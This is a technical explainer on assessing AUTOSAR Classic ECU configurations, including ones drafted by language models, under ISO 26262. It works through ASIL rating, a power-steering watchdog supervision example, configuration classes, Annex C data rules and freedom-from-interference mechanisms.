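# Assessing machine-generated AUTOSAR configuration under ISO 26262

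## AUTOSAR, ISO 26262 and who checks a car's software

AUTOSAR (AUTomotive Open System ARchitecture) is a family of specifications for the software in a car's electronic control units, or ECUs. Carmakers and their suppliers use the international standard ISO 26262 to argue that a car's electrical and electronic systems are acceptably safe. Both apply when an AUTOSAR-based ECU controls something that can hurt people, such as the steering or the brakes. Engineers adapt AUTOSAR software to a particular vehicle by choosing thousands of settings, and tools then generate code from them. Language models, AI systems that produce text or code from a prompt, have begun to draft those settings, and someone has to decide whether the result is fit for a car.

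### Control units and software layers

An ECU is a small computer with a fixed job. It takes in signals from sensors and from other ECUs on the vehicle's network, and it controls an electrical output, such as the current to a motor. Carmakers were putting over fifty ECUs in a vehicle by 2012, according to *Formal Methods Based Acceptance Testing for AUTOSAR Exchangeability* (2012). In electric power steering, for example, an ECU measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel and calculates how much torque a motor should add. It also needs the vehicle's speed for this calculation, which may come over the network from a brake ECU built by a different company.

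Carmakers and suppliers, including BMW, Bosch, Continental and Volkswagen, founded AUTOSAR in July 2003 to make their cooperation manageable. Ford, Toyota and General Motors had joined by the end of 2004. *AUTOSAR expands activities with Standard Acceptance Tests* (Embedded Computing Design) describes the aim as making software and hardware easier to exchange and update, so that the industry could keep control of increasingly complex electronics. By February 2026 the partnership had 309 member companies.

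In AUTOSAR's *Layered Software Architecture*, an ECU's software has three layers above the chip. Application components, at the top, do the work that the driver notices, such as calculating the steering torque. The basic software, at the bottom, is a set of standard modules for jobs that every ECU has, among them the operating system, network communication, memory and the watchdog (which reacts when a program stops responding). Between them sits the runtime environment, or RTE, a layer of generated code. Components exchange data with each other and with the basic software only through the RTE, as MathWorks explains in *What Is AUTOSAR?*

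For example, a steering component might use the vehicle speed, which the brake ECU sends over the network. A driver module in the basic software receives the message, communication modules unpack it, and the RTE passes the value to the component. The component's programmer does not need to know which ECU sent the message or which chip received it, but someone has to specify in the configuration which message carries the speed, how often it should arrive and what happens when it doesn't.

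AUTOSAR publishes two platforms. The Classic Platform is for small control units with hard real-time deadlines, where a late answer counts as a failure. Engineers typically write Classic software for one type of vehicle, and it stays the same for the vehicle's lifetime, according to MathWorks's *Comparison of AUTOSAR Classic and Adaptive Platforms*. The Adaptive Platform, first released in 2017, is for the much more powerful computers that automated driving needs. Its operating system is based on POSIX, a standard set of interfaces that Linux also largely follows. Carmakers can add or update its applications after the car leaves the factory. The large body of settings that tools turn into C code before the build belongs to the Classic Platform.

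### What AUTOSAR's tests cover

AUTOSAR mainly produces specifications of how modules should behave and an XML format, ARXML, that companies use to exchange designs and configurations. Vendors write the software, and AUTOSAR has tried two ways of checking whether their modules follow the specifications.

The earlier one was conformance testing. Under AUTOSAR's *Conformance Test Process Definition Path A-C* (2008), an accredited agency could run a test suite on a product and attest the result, or the supplier could become an accredited agency for its own products and declare conformance itself. Either route let the supplier market the product under the AUTOSAR name with a release number.

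A communication module can behave quite differently under different parameter values. *Formal Methods Based Acceptance Testing for AUTOSAR Exchangeability* reports that testing with hand-written cases had failed for this reason, and describes generating the test cases automatically instead.

AUTOSAR released its first standard acceptance tests at the end of 2014, and its *Requirements on Acceptance Tests* is part of Release 1.2, from December 2016. The tests are optional. *Overview of Acceptance Tests* explains that they treat the basic software and the RTE together as a black box and check the behavior visible to an application or on the network. In one test, a component sends the values 0 and 100, the configuration prescribes the scaling 10x + 200, and the receiving component must get 200 and 1,200. That configuration is made for the test, and AUTOSAR does not intend the tests to check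 the configuration of a production project. They test code generators only indirectly, through the generated code. A vendor's software can therefore pass every test and still be wrongly configured when it goes into a car.

AUTOSAR also does not certify that anything is safe. Its *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) does not assign ISO 26262 safety grades to parts of the architecture, because a safe design depends on the hardware, the product's safety goals and the development process. The architecture is meant to support systems up to the highest grade, but AUTOSAR warns that engineers can still build unsafe systems with its safety mechanisms.

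### ISO 26262 and its parts

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011, for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in 2018, covers all road vehicles except mopeds, according to Ansys' *What Is ISO 26262?* The standard deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

ISO 26262 covers less than it may seem to. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) discusses it alongside two related standards. ISO 26262 applies if a software fault makes the steering motor pull to the left. ISO 21448 applies if a lane-keeping system works as designed but its camera misreads a faded line. ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity, applies if an attacker sends false commands to the steering.

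| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary |
| 2 | Management: duties of the organisation, safety culture, confirmation measures |
| 3 | Concept phase: hazard analysis, safety goals, functional safety concept |
| 4 | Development at the system level, including integration and testing |
| 5 | Development at the hardware level |
| 6 | Development at the software level |
| 7 | Production, operation, service and decommissioning |
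| 8 | Supporting processes, such as change management and confidence in software tools |
| 9 | Analyses, including how to divide an integrity level between elements |
| 10 | Guidelines on the standard as a whole |
| 11 | Guidelines for semiconductors |
| 12 | Adaptation for motorcycles |

Of the twelve parts of ISO 26262, the most relevant to a generated configuration are Part 6, which includes requirements for configurable software, and Part 8, which includes rules on tools. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 but now lists it for revision, and Ward expects a third edition of the standard around the end of 2027. He also observes that the standard specifies what a company must do but not necessarily how, and that some companies still treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

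### From a hazard to a software requirement

Work under the standard starts with the vehicle and moves down towards the code. The team first defines the "item", the system under study, such as the power steering. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, it identifies how the item could malfunction and rates the risk of each malfunction in ordinary driving situations. It then writes safety goals, which are vehicle-level requirements such as preventing unintended loss of steering assistance. Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

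The team then turns the safety goal into requirements. A functional safety requirement might be to detect a failed torque sensor and warn the driver. Technical safety requirements divide that task between hardware and software, and software safety requirements state what the code must do. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL, unless the team splits the ASIL between sufficiently independent elements under the rules of Part 9.

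In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, a study for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018) worked through the concept phase and arrived at four safety goals and 125 safety requirements for a single steering system. The possible causes of trouble they list include a network message with too low a priority, which could delay the warning to the driver that steering assistance is off. In an AUTOSAR project, such a priority is typically a configuration value.

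Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They specify and design down the left side and test up the right, checking each result against the step opposite. ISO (2018) lists the software steps in its summary of Part 6. On the way down, the team writes the software safety requirements, designs the architecture, and designs and codes the individual units. On the way up, it verifies the units, then the integrated software, and finally tests the embedded software against those requirements. Part 4 describes a larger V for the whole system, which contains this one and ends with validation in the vehicle. A wrong setting introduced on the left side will reach the car unless some check on the right side happens to depend on it.

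### How a hazard gets its ASIL

The rating depends on three judgements. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and controllability is how well the driver or others nearby could avoid that harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
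| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

A table in Part 3 assigns an ASIL or "QM" (quality management) to every combination of the classes from 1 upwards. QM means that the hazard needs no ASIL and ordinary quality processes are enough. Adding the three class numbers gives the same results as the table: a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A hazard in class 0 on any of the three scales gets no ASIL.

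Becker and colleagues applied this to the unintended loss of steering assistance. They used the 2011 edition, but the second edition kept the same rating table. In this hazard the motor suddenly stops helping and nothing warns the driver, although the steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. The team rated one driving situation after another, including these:

| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Rating |
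|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go city traffic, hardly any pedestrians | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Moving off in a car park, a few pedestrians | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Stop-and-go city traffic, pedestrians present | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Entering or leaving a ramp, 40–100 km/h | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Country road, 40–100 km/h | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| High speed, 100–130 km/h | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
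| Very high speed, over 130 km/h | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |

On the country road, a collision with another vehicle could kill (S3). People drive in such conditions often, for more than a tenth of average driving time (E4). But the driver can still steer by muscle, so the team judged the situation simply controllable (C1). These ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. The rating is no higher at greater speeds, and above 130 km/h it drops to ASIL A because people drive that fast less often. The worst rating applies to the hazard as a whole, so the hazard is rated ASIL B.

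Controllability strongly affects the ASIL. Becker and colleagues also gave S3 and E4 to two other steering hazards at 100 to 130 km/h in good conditions. They rated controllability C2 if the car steers less than the driver asks, which results in ASIL C, and C3 if it steers in a way that nobody asked for, which results in ASIL D.

The B rating for lost assistance also depends on a stated assumption that manual steering still works and is sufficient. Another team, with a heavier vehicle or a weaker driver in mind, might well choose C2 and end up a level higher. For some designs, the assumption doesn't hold. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, also covers steer-by-wire, in which the driver's input normally reaches the wheels only as an electronic signal. The comparable hazard there is that the car stops responding to the steering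 wheel.

Failures of this kind have happened in cars on the road. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an engineering analysis of power-steering loss in about 376,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after a recall and a remote software fix. Steering became harder, especially in low-speed manoeuvres, which are among the situations rated only A or QM in the table above.

### The companies and the checkers

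A carmaker usually defines the item, carries out the hazard analysis and passes requirements to its suppliers. The ECU supplier develops the application software or integrates the carmaker's own, and it typically configures the AUTOSAR modules but seldom writes them. Specialised vendors such as Vector, Elektrobit and ETAS sell basic software and the tools to edit a configuration and generate code from it. A vendor often does not know which car its product will end up in. It therefore has to make assumptions about the product's use and document them so that customers can check whether they hold.

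Checking the work is a separate role. ISO 26262 provides for three "confirmation measures", which Ansys describes. A confirmation review evaluates a single work product, such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit checks whether the project's processes meet the standard. The functional safety assessment draws on both to evaluate whether the project has achieved the standard's objectives. The assessor may be an employee in another department or someone outside the company, depending on how much independence the ASIL requires.

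Many outside assessors come from the TÜV companies, German inspection groups such as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD. These companies assess projects for a fee and also certify components, software tools and development processes.

A company can comply with ISO 26262 without any such certificate, because the standard does not require certification by a TÜV company or anyone else. The standard is not itself a law, although approval authorities apply vehicle law of their own. Much of the pressure to follow it is commercial. Most carmakers demand evidence of compliance because recalls cost so much, according to Ansys, which sells safety-analysis software and so has an interest in the demand. The evidence they ask for varies from contract to contract, and a supplier may have to produce a certificate that the standard does not require.

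## How an AUTOSAR configuration becomes code

AUTOSAR calls the route from a vehicle design to a program in an ECU its methodology. AUTOSAR's *Methodology for Classic Platform* (2025) lists the tasks and the files that pass between them, and leaves companies free to fit both into their own development processes. In simplified form, the work for one ECU runs like this:

| Step | Who usually does it | Result |
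|---|---|---|
| System description | Carmaker | The vehicle's components, ECUs, networks and messages |
| ECU extract | Carmaker | The part of that description that concerns one ECU |
| ECU configuration | ECU supplier | Values for the basic software modules and the RTE |
| Validation | ECU supplier, in a configuration tool | Errors and warnings to resolve |
| Generation | ECU supplier, with the software vendor's generators | C source and header files |
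| Compilation and linking | ECU supplier | The executable program |

### From the vehicle to one ECU

The carmaker's engineers first describe which software components exchange which data, without deciding where any component will run. AUTOSAR calls this view the Virtual Functional Bus. For the power steering, they would record that the torque calculation needs the vehicle speed. The engineers then define the ECUs and networks, assign each component to an ECU and draw up the communication matrix, a list of the messages that each ECU sends and receives. The vehicle speed becomes a signal in a particular message from the brake ECU only at this point.

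Carmakers often share this design work with their suppliers, giving each one a "system extract" that covers its part of the vehicle. The supplier treats the extract as a requirement, but it may rearrange the components within its own ECUs and add private ECUs and networks that the other suppliers don't see.

The next step is the ECU extract, which has the same format as the system description but contains only what matters for one ECU, with every composite component broken down into its smallest parts. According to Vector's training material, the carmaker typically generates the extract, and its content varies a good deal. Some carmakers describe only the network, while others also include the software components, either as a specification or fully implemented. A supplier whose customer has not fully moved to AUTOSAR may get only an older kind of network database, such as a .dbc or FIBEX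 file, and has to build the configuration from that. Suppliers doing similar work can therefore have to supply very different information themselves.

### Filling in the configuration

The ECU extract defines only what must be consistent across ECUs. For example, it specifies which message carries the vehicle speed, but not which operating-system task will process that message. The supplier has to decide the remaining details for every basic software module in the ECU.

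A tool combines the extract, the application components and the vendor's basic software into a base configuration. It uses the parameter definitions that come with each basic software module and the preset or recommended values that many modules include. It also accounts for the components' "service needs", such as a component's need to store data while the ignition is off.

After that, the work is mainly editing. Engineers define the operating-system tasks and assign runnables to them. A runnable is a piece of application behavior that the RTE triggers, for instance at a fixed interval. Engineers also configure the modules for communication, diagnostics, memory, the watchdog and so on. AUTOSAR prescribes no general order and assumes that engineers will work in parallel and repeat steps, but some modules depend on others. For example, the diagnostics settings affect what the memory module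 has to store, so engineers normally configure diagnostics first. If a component moves to another ECU or someone replaces its implementation, engineers have to configure the RTE again.

All the values end up in one description in a standard AUTOSAR format, and each module's generator reads the part it needs. Tools may use a different format internally. For example, Vector's *DaVinci Configurator Classic*, a current commercial tool, stores its projects as JSON.

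### What a parameter definition contains

*Automated Generation and Integration of AUTOSAR ECU Configurations* (Sreeram, 2019) explains that one ARXML file defines which parameters exist and what restrictions apply to them, and another contains the values for a particular ECU. An engineer can therefore set only the parameters that the first file defines, and only to values it allows.

A definition groups parameters into containers, which can hold further containers. Each parameter has a type. AUTOSAR's *Specification of ECU Configuration* (2022) defines types for Boolean values, integers, floating-point numbers, strings and enumerations (a choice from a fixed list), and special types for things such as function names. A numerical parameter can have a permitted range. Some parameters are derived, meaning that a formula calculates their value from other parameters.

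Every container and parameter also has a multiplicity, the number of times it may occur. For example, the Watchdog Manager must have between 1 and 255 modes, and each mode can have between 0 and 65,535 "alive supervisions", a kind of check described below. A lower limit of 0 makes an element optional, so a watchdog configuration that supervises nothing can still satisfy all the multiplicities.

Some references connect one part of the ECU configuration to another. An alive supervision, for instance, must refer to the point in the program that it monitors. Other references point outside the ECU configuration, for example to a signal in the ECU extract.

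AUTOSAR publishes a standardised definition for each module, and the vendor derives its own version from it. The vendor's version may add parameters for its implementation, and an attribute called "origin" shows where each definition comes from. Someone who knows only the AUTOSAR specifications therefore doesn't know everything that has to be set in a real product. For example, one of the watchdog containers in Sreeram's work at the supplier APAG Elektronik is called WdgMSeid, a name that AUTOSAR's standard definition of the module does not use.

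### The watchdog example

Suppose the steering software has a runnable that calculates the motor torque every 10 milliseconds. If the runnable stops running, the motor may keep applying an outdated torque. The supplier therefore wants the ECU to detect when the runnable runs too rarely or too often.

The Watchdog Manager, a basic software module, can do this. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) describes three kinds of supervision. Logical supervision checks whether parts of a program run in the right order, and deadline supervision checks how long the program takes from one point to another. Alive supervision, which this example uses, counts how often a program reaches a marked point, called a checkpoint. The developer marks a checkpoint in the runnable by inserting a call to WdgM_CheckpointReached, and each call raises a counter by one.

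The Watchdog Manager also runs periodically. The time from one run to the next is the supervision cycle, here 20 milliseconds. It examines the counter only after a set number of these cycles, here five, so it looks at a window of 100 milliseconds. A runnable that starts every 10 milliseconds should report ten times in that window. Because the two don't run in perfect step, a report can fall just before or just after the edge of a window, and the supplier allows for one missing and one extra report. The count passes if

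expected − minimum margin ≤ count ≤ expected + maximum margin

which here means

10 − 1 ≤ count ≤ 10 + 1.

Counts of 9, 10 and 11 pass, and any other count fails. The check covers only the total, so ten reports in a burst at the end of the window would also pass.

The supplier needs five settings for this, all in a container called WdgMAliveSupervision:

| Parameter | Meaning | Permitted values | Example |
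|---|---|---|---|
| WdgMExpectedAliveIndications | Reports expected per window | 0 to 65,535 | 10 |
| WdgMMinMargin | Reports that may be missing | 0 to 255 | 1 |
| WdgMMaxMargin | Extra reports allowed | 0 to 255 | 1 |
| WdgMSupervisionReferenceCycle | Length of the window, in supervision cycles | 1 to 65,535 | 5 |
| WdgMAliveSupervisionCheckpointRef | The checkpoint to count | Reference to one checkpoint | TorqueCheckpoint |

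Each of the five must occur exactly once, and AUTOSAR gives none of them a default value. In the configuration file they would look roughly like this, with the long path names shortened and some attributes left out:

```xml
<ECUC-CONTAINER-VALUE>
  <SHORT-NAME>TorqueAlive</SHORT-NAME>
  <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMAliveSupervision</DEFINITION-REF>
  <PARAMETER-VALUES>
    <ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
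      <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMExpectedAliveIndications</DEFINITION-REF>
      <VALUE>10</VALUE>
    </ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
    <ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
      <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMMinMargin</DEFINITION-REF>
      <VALUE>1</VALUE>
    </ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
    <ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
      <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMMaxMargin</DEFINITION-REF>
      <VALUE>1</VALUE>
    </ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
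    <ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
      <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMSupervisionReferenceCycle</DEFINITION-REF>
      <VALUE>5</VALUE>
    </ECUC-NUMERICAL-PARAM-VALUE>
  </PARAMETER-VALUES>
  <REFERENCE-VALUES>
    <ECUC-REFERENCE-VALUE>
      <DEFINITION-REF>.../WdgMAliveSupervisionCheckpointRef</DEFINITION-REF>
      <VALUE-REF>.../TorqueCheckpoint</VALUE-REF>
    </ECUC-REFERENCE-VALUE>
  </REFERENCE-VALUES>
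</ECUC-CONTAINER-VALUE>
```

The 10 in the fragment is correct only while the runnable's period stays at 10 milliseconds and the supervision cycle stays at 100 milliseconds. Neither value appears in the fragment. The period is in the software component's description, which another team or company may have written. The cycle length is in the Watchdog Manager's timing configuration, where AUTOSAR expresses it in seconds.

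Two further settings determine what happens after a bad count. One sets how many failed windows the Watchdog Manager tolerates, and the other delays its reaction, for example to give the software time to save the cause of the error. Both are 0 in this example, so a single count of 8 triggers the reaction. The Watchdog Manager then stops authorizing the signal that prevents the hardware watchdog from resetting the chip, and the reset follows soon afterwards. The driver may briefly lose steering assistance while the ECU restarts.

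The specification itself appears to contain an error. Its appendix gives a sample algorithm for the same check, with one inequality for each limit, but uses the minimum margin in both. This has no effect when both margins are 1, but if the maximum margin were 3, a developer who copied the algorithm would get an upper limit of 11 instead of 13.

### Validation, generation and the build

Before generating code, the supplier has the configuration tool check the values. DaVinci Configurator Classic has checks for each module and lets an engineer apply a recommended fix with one click. In the example, a tool could detect that a margin of 300 is out of range or that the reference leads to a checkpoint that doesn't exist. But an expected count of 100 would be within the permitted range, so whether a tool flags it depends on the vendor's built-in checks. A one-click fix can clear an error message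 without producing the value that the steering needs.

AUTOSAR regulates this step only lightly. Anyone who defines a parameter can attach validation conditions to it, but in 2020 AUTOSAR removed a chapter of rules for configuration editors. It does not specify the generators in detail either, and only assumes that each one checks its own part of the configuration for errors, consistency and completeness. A watchdog generator that checks only its own part might never read the runnable's period.

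Each generator then translates the abstract parameters into data structures that fit the module's code and the chip. For the watchdog, the result might look like this (the layout is made up, since every vendor chooses its own):

```c
const AliveSupervision aliveSupervisions[] = {
  /* checkpoint, expected, min margin, max margin, cycles */
  { TORQUE_CHECKPOINT, 10u, 1u, 1u, 5u }
};
```

The Watchdog Manager's program code can stay the same from one ECU to the next and reads these numbers while the ECU runs. Other generators produce the RTE and the operating-system files, including the code that starts the runnable every 10 milliseconds.

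Finally, a compiler translates the generated files and the application code into machine code, and a linker joins the resulting pieces with any precompiled libraries and modules. The compiler would reject a misspelled name in the structure above, but it would accept either 10 or 100 as the value.

### When a value takes effect

Not every value becomes fixed at the same moment. AUTOSAR distinguishes three configuration classes.

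A pre-compile value goes into the source code before compilation, so the supplier has to recompile to change it. Setting the value this early lets the build leave out code that the ECU doesn't need. For example, if the supplier switches off the parameter WdgMVersionInfoApi, the build omits the function that reports the module's version number.

A link-time value is in a separate file, which the supplier compiles and then links to the module. The supplier can therefore configure a module even if the vendor delivers it only as object code, without the source. The value is fixed after linking.

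A post-build value is stored at a known place in the ECU's memory, and the supplier can replace it later. The build produces two files to load into the ECU, one with the program and one with the post-build data, and an update replaces only the data. Alternatively, the supplier can include several sets of values in the build and have the ECU select one when it starts. Sreeram points out that a compiler or linker detects a configuration that is missing altogether, but when the post-build data are loaded separately, nothing guarantees that the right data are in the expected place, and a mistake shows up only when the ECU runs.

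The developers of a module fix the class of each parameter when they implement the module, and one module can mix classes. Under AUTOSAR, the Watchdog Manager can come in a pre-compile variant and a post-build variant. A checkpoint's identifying number is a pre-compile value in both, but the five settings in the table above are post-build values in the post-build variant. With that variant, a supplier could change the limits of 9 and 11 in a finished ECU without changing the executable. Any tests the team had already run on that executable would have covered only the old limits.

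### Rules, search and language models

Tools were doing much of this work long before language models existed. AUTOSAR's ECU configuration specification for Release 3.0 (2007) already included the three configuration classes and a step for generating the base configuration. Design tools can also produce the ECU extract. MathWorks' *Export AUTOSAR Architecture ECU Extract* describes how to export one from an architecture model through a menu. Code generators, compilers and linkers are standard tools.

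These tools derive their output from the input by rules set in advance, so the same version of a tool should give the same result from the same input. In the watchdog example, a rule could divide the 100-millisecond window by the runnable's 10-millisecond period and enter 10 as the expected count. If an engineer later changed the period to 20 milliseconds, the rule would give 5.

Companies also write such generators themselves. Sreeram built one at APAG Elektronik, using templates in Xtend, a programming language that translates into Java. A template contains the text of the future C file with gaps in it. The generator reads the values from the ARXML description, fills the gaps and writes the .c and .h files. It won't run if the template's version number doesn't match the one the user requested. Sreeram, Khalid and Noczensky (2020) presented the method in *Automated Generation of AUTOSAR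 ECU Configurations Using Xtend*, with the watchdog driver as their example, and they expect it to save developers work. A person still has to choose the values that the generator turns into code.

A fixed rule can also be bad. A sample template from the thesis turns a missing reference to a checkpoint into a 0 in the C file, with a comment that the module is missing. A compiler ignores comments, and 0 may well be the number of a real checkpoint. The same template selects some Boolean values by their position in a list, so reordering the list could make it read the wrong value. However, a reviewer can find such weaknesses by reading the template, and a correction then applies to every later configuration.

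More recently, Daware, Garg and Pasupuleti (2026) proposed a broader in-house toolchain in *A Scalable ArTOP-Based in-House Toolchain for Automated AUTOSAR Configuration*. They argue that commercial tools cost too much and are hard to automate, and that the free Python alternatives are immature and raise questions of security and liability. Their toolchain uses ArTOP, a platform for building AUTOSAR tools, which the AUTOSAR consortium updates with each release. It lets a company add its own validation rules and steps for transforming one description into another. Other programs can control it through an interface, which Daware and colleagues see as a way to bring in generative AI for writing configurations and checking their compliance. They call the toolchain "fully validated", but this is not the same as tool qualification under ISO 26262.

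In search, or optimisation, engineers specify what a good configuration has to achieve, and a program tries many candidates and keeps the best one it finds. This suits problems in which the settings affect one another, such as assigning dozens of runnables to tasks and prioritising the tasks so that everything finishes on time. AUTOSAR's methodology allows for this, since engineers can model the ECU's timing from a draft configuration, use the result to improve the configuration, and repeat. For the steering, a program might look for a schedule in which the torque runnable is never delayed by more than a few milliseconds. A person can often check the resulting schedule against the stated limits without retracing the search. However, if the engineers forgot to state a limit, the program may well return a schedule that violates it.

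A language model proposes values from a description in ordinary language. An engineer might give it the parameter definitions and ask for supervision of the torque runnable over 100 milliseconds, allowing one report too few or too many. The model might return the fragment shown above. It generates the text from the prompt and from patterns learned in training, without a written rule that leads from the request to the number 10. The answer may change if the engineer rewords the request or repeats it. However, a language model can work from a requirements document that no existing rule covers, so it can help with the editing that engineers have mostly done by hand. Experiments are needed to measure how often its values are correct.

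The three methods can also work together. DaVinci Configurator Classic accepts Groovy and Kotlin scripts that can change parameters and apply solutions to validation errors. A language model could write such a script, and engineers could review it once and run it on many configurations. The values would then come from a fixed rule. If the model writes the values directly, someone has to check each new set. The generator treats a 10 in the ARXML file the same way whether an engineer typed it, a script calculated it or a language model proposed it, so a team that wants to know later where the number came from has to keep its own record.

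## Finding which configuration settings matter for safety

Many values in an ECU configuration, such as the version number in a diagnostic reply, could be wrong without hurting anyone. But an incorrect margin in the watchdog configuration could leave the steering motor running on an outdated torque value. To find the settings that matter for safety, engineers start from the safety requirements and trace each one to the values it depends on. Annex C of ISO 26262 Part 6 gives rules for handling those values.

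### Annex C and the ASIL of a setting

Annex C of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is normative, so a project that claims compliance has to follow it or justify the exception. It distinguishes two kinds of data. Configuration data control how the software is built, such as a switch that leaves out a function. Calibration data are parameter values that engineers apply after the build, such as the curve that relates vehicle speed to steering assistance.

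| | Configuration data | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| What to specify | Valid values, purpose, range, scaling, units, dependencies between values | The same, plus any dependence on the operating state or on configuration data |
| ASIL | Highest ASIL of the configurable software that the data apply to | Highest ASIL of the software safety requirements that the data can violate |
| What to verify | Values are within range, fit the software design and are compatible with each other | The specification fits the safety requirements and the design, and the released values fit the specification |
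| Protection against unintended changes | No specific rule in Annex C | Plausibility checks, redundant storage, error-detecting codes |

"Configuration" has a broader meaning in AUTOSAR than in ISO 26262. AUTOSAR's pre-compile and link-time values are configuration data in ISO 26262's sense, but a post-build value looks more like calibration data. A project should decide early how to treat post-build values, since the rules for configuration data and calibration data differ.

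The two ASIL rules can give different results. If the Watchdog Manager has to meet an ASIL D requirement, the rule for configuration data makes all its settings ASIL D, including WdgMVersionInfoApi, the switch for reporting the version number. A value that can't violate any safety requirement needs no ASIL under the rule for calibration data. Because configuration data gets its ASIL from the module, that ASIL doesn't help an engineer find the critical values inside the module.

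The requirement to specify dependencies is more helpful, because if the specification states how the expected count depends on the runnable's period and the window, a reviewer or checking tool can check the configured value against it.

Values can also change after a correct build, for instance through a memory fault. AUTOSAR lists "corruption of configuration" among the six top-level failures it considers for its platforms. For calibration data, ISO highly recommends plausibility checks at every ASIL, and redundant storage and error-detecting codes at ASIL D.

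### Following one requirement to its settings

An outdated torque value could cause unintended steering, a hazard that Becker and colleagues rated ASIL D. Suppose the resulting software safety requirement is that the ECU must reset within 150 milliseconds of the torque runnable's last run.

The supplier chooses alive supervision to meet it, with the values from the earlier example. In the worst case, the runnable reports nine times in one window and then stops. Nine reports are enough, so this window passes. The next window contains no reports and fails, but only when it ends. Leaving aside small variations in timing, the longest time from the last run to detection is

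window × (1 + tolerated failed windows) + runnable period × (minimum margin + 1)

which here means

100 × (1 + 0) + 10 × (1 + 1) = 120 milliseconds.

That leaves 30 milliseconds for the hardware watchdog to run out and reset the chip. If its timeout is 50 milliseconds, the ECU can miss the requirement even though every value in the Watchdog Manager is set as intended. If someone raises the number of tolerated windows from 0 to 1, perhaps to stop unwanted resets during testing, detection alone can take 220 milliseconds.

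This requirement therefore depends on about a dozen values, including the five supervision settings, the number of tolerated windows, the delay before the reaction, the supervision cycle, the runnable's period and the hardware watchdog's timeout. It also depends on the Watchdog Manager's mode, because each mode has its own list of supervisions and the torque runnable's supervision may be missing from some lists. Several of these values are outside the Watchdog Manager's configuration, so an engineer who reviews only that module will miss them.

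Engineers can also work back from the design to the requirements. Part 6 calls for a safety analysis of the software architecture, partly to identify which parts of the software are safety-related. In one method that ISO describes, an engineer applies guide words to each function in turn. For the watchdog, the engineer might ask what happens if a report comes late, too often or not at all.

The team then needs to record what it found. AUTOSAR's XML format can record an element's ASIL, and an example in AUTOSAR's safety overview marks a component as ASIL B. The example appears to lack a closing tag, so a tool would probably reject an exact copy. AUTOSAR also has safety extensions for linking a safety mechanism to the requirement it serves. If someone later changes the runnable's period, the team can use such a link to find the requirement to check again.

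### Freedom from interference

The steering ECU may also run software that has nothing to do with safety, such as a component that logs statistics for the workshop. Under Part 6, the supplier must develop all the embedded software to the highest ASIL of any component, unless it can show that the components can safely coexist. This requires freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in the logging component can spread to the torque calculation and violate a safety requirement. With that evidence, the supplier can develop the logging component under ordinary quality management instead of having to meet ASIL D for the component and its configuration.

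Annex D of Part 6 gives examples of interference through memory, through timing and execution, and through the exchange of information. *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (AUTOSAR, 2024) describes four mechanisms against such faults, all of which must be configured correctly to protect a car.

| Mechanism | Main settings | Failure it guards against | A wrong setting that defeats it |
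|---|---|---|---|
| Memory partitioning | Assignment of components to OS-Applications, OsTrusted, OsTrustedApplicationWithProtection | One component overwrites another's data | Logging component marked as trusted, without protection |
| Timing protection | OsTaskExecutionBudget, OsTaskTimeFrame, lock budgets | A task takes processor time that others need | Budget far above the task's normal running time |
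| Program-flow supervision | Expected count and margins, WdgMDeadlineMin, WdgMDeadlineMax, permitted order of checkpoints | A program stops, runs late or runs in the wrong order | Minimum margin as large as the expected count |
| End-to-end protection | Profile, Data ID, permitted jump of the message counter | A message is lost, repeated, corrupted or misdirected | The same Data ID for two messages, which hides a misdirected one |

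We inferred the wrong settings in the table from how the mechanisms work, not from failures reported in vehicles. We did not examine recall files for defects caused by configuration or calibration data.

### Memory partitioning

AUTOSAR's operating system groups tasks and interrupt routines into "OS-Applications", which can be trusted or non-trusted. If code in a non-trusted OS-Application tries to write to another one's memory, the chip's memory protection unit blocks the write. A trusted OS-Application may have unrestricted access. According to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Operating System* (2025), the supplier can apply the same write restrictions to a trusted OS-Application by switching on OsTrustedApplicationWithProtection.

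Memory protection separates OS-Applications from each other. If a logging component and a torque component are in the same OS-Application, a faulty pointer in the logging component can overwrite the torque component's data. Some operating systems can also separate the tasks within an OS-Application, but AUTOSAR makes this optional.

An engineer can also remove the barrier by marking the logging component's OS-Application as trusted. They might do this late in a project to get rid of an access violation or to save the processor time spent switching between partitions. The ECU would still pass its functional tests, since the barrier matters only when a component malfunctions. Part 6 therefore requires evidence from integration testing that the partitioning is effective. For example, a tester could make the logging component attempt a forbidden write and check that the chip blocks it.

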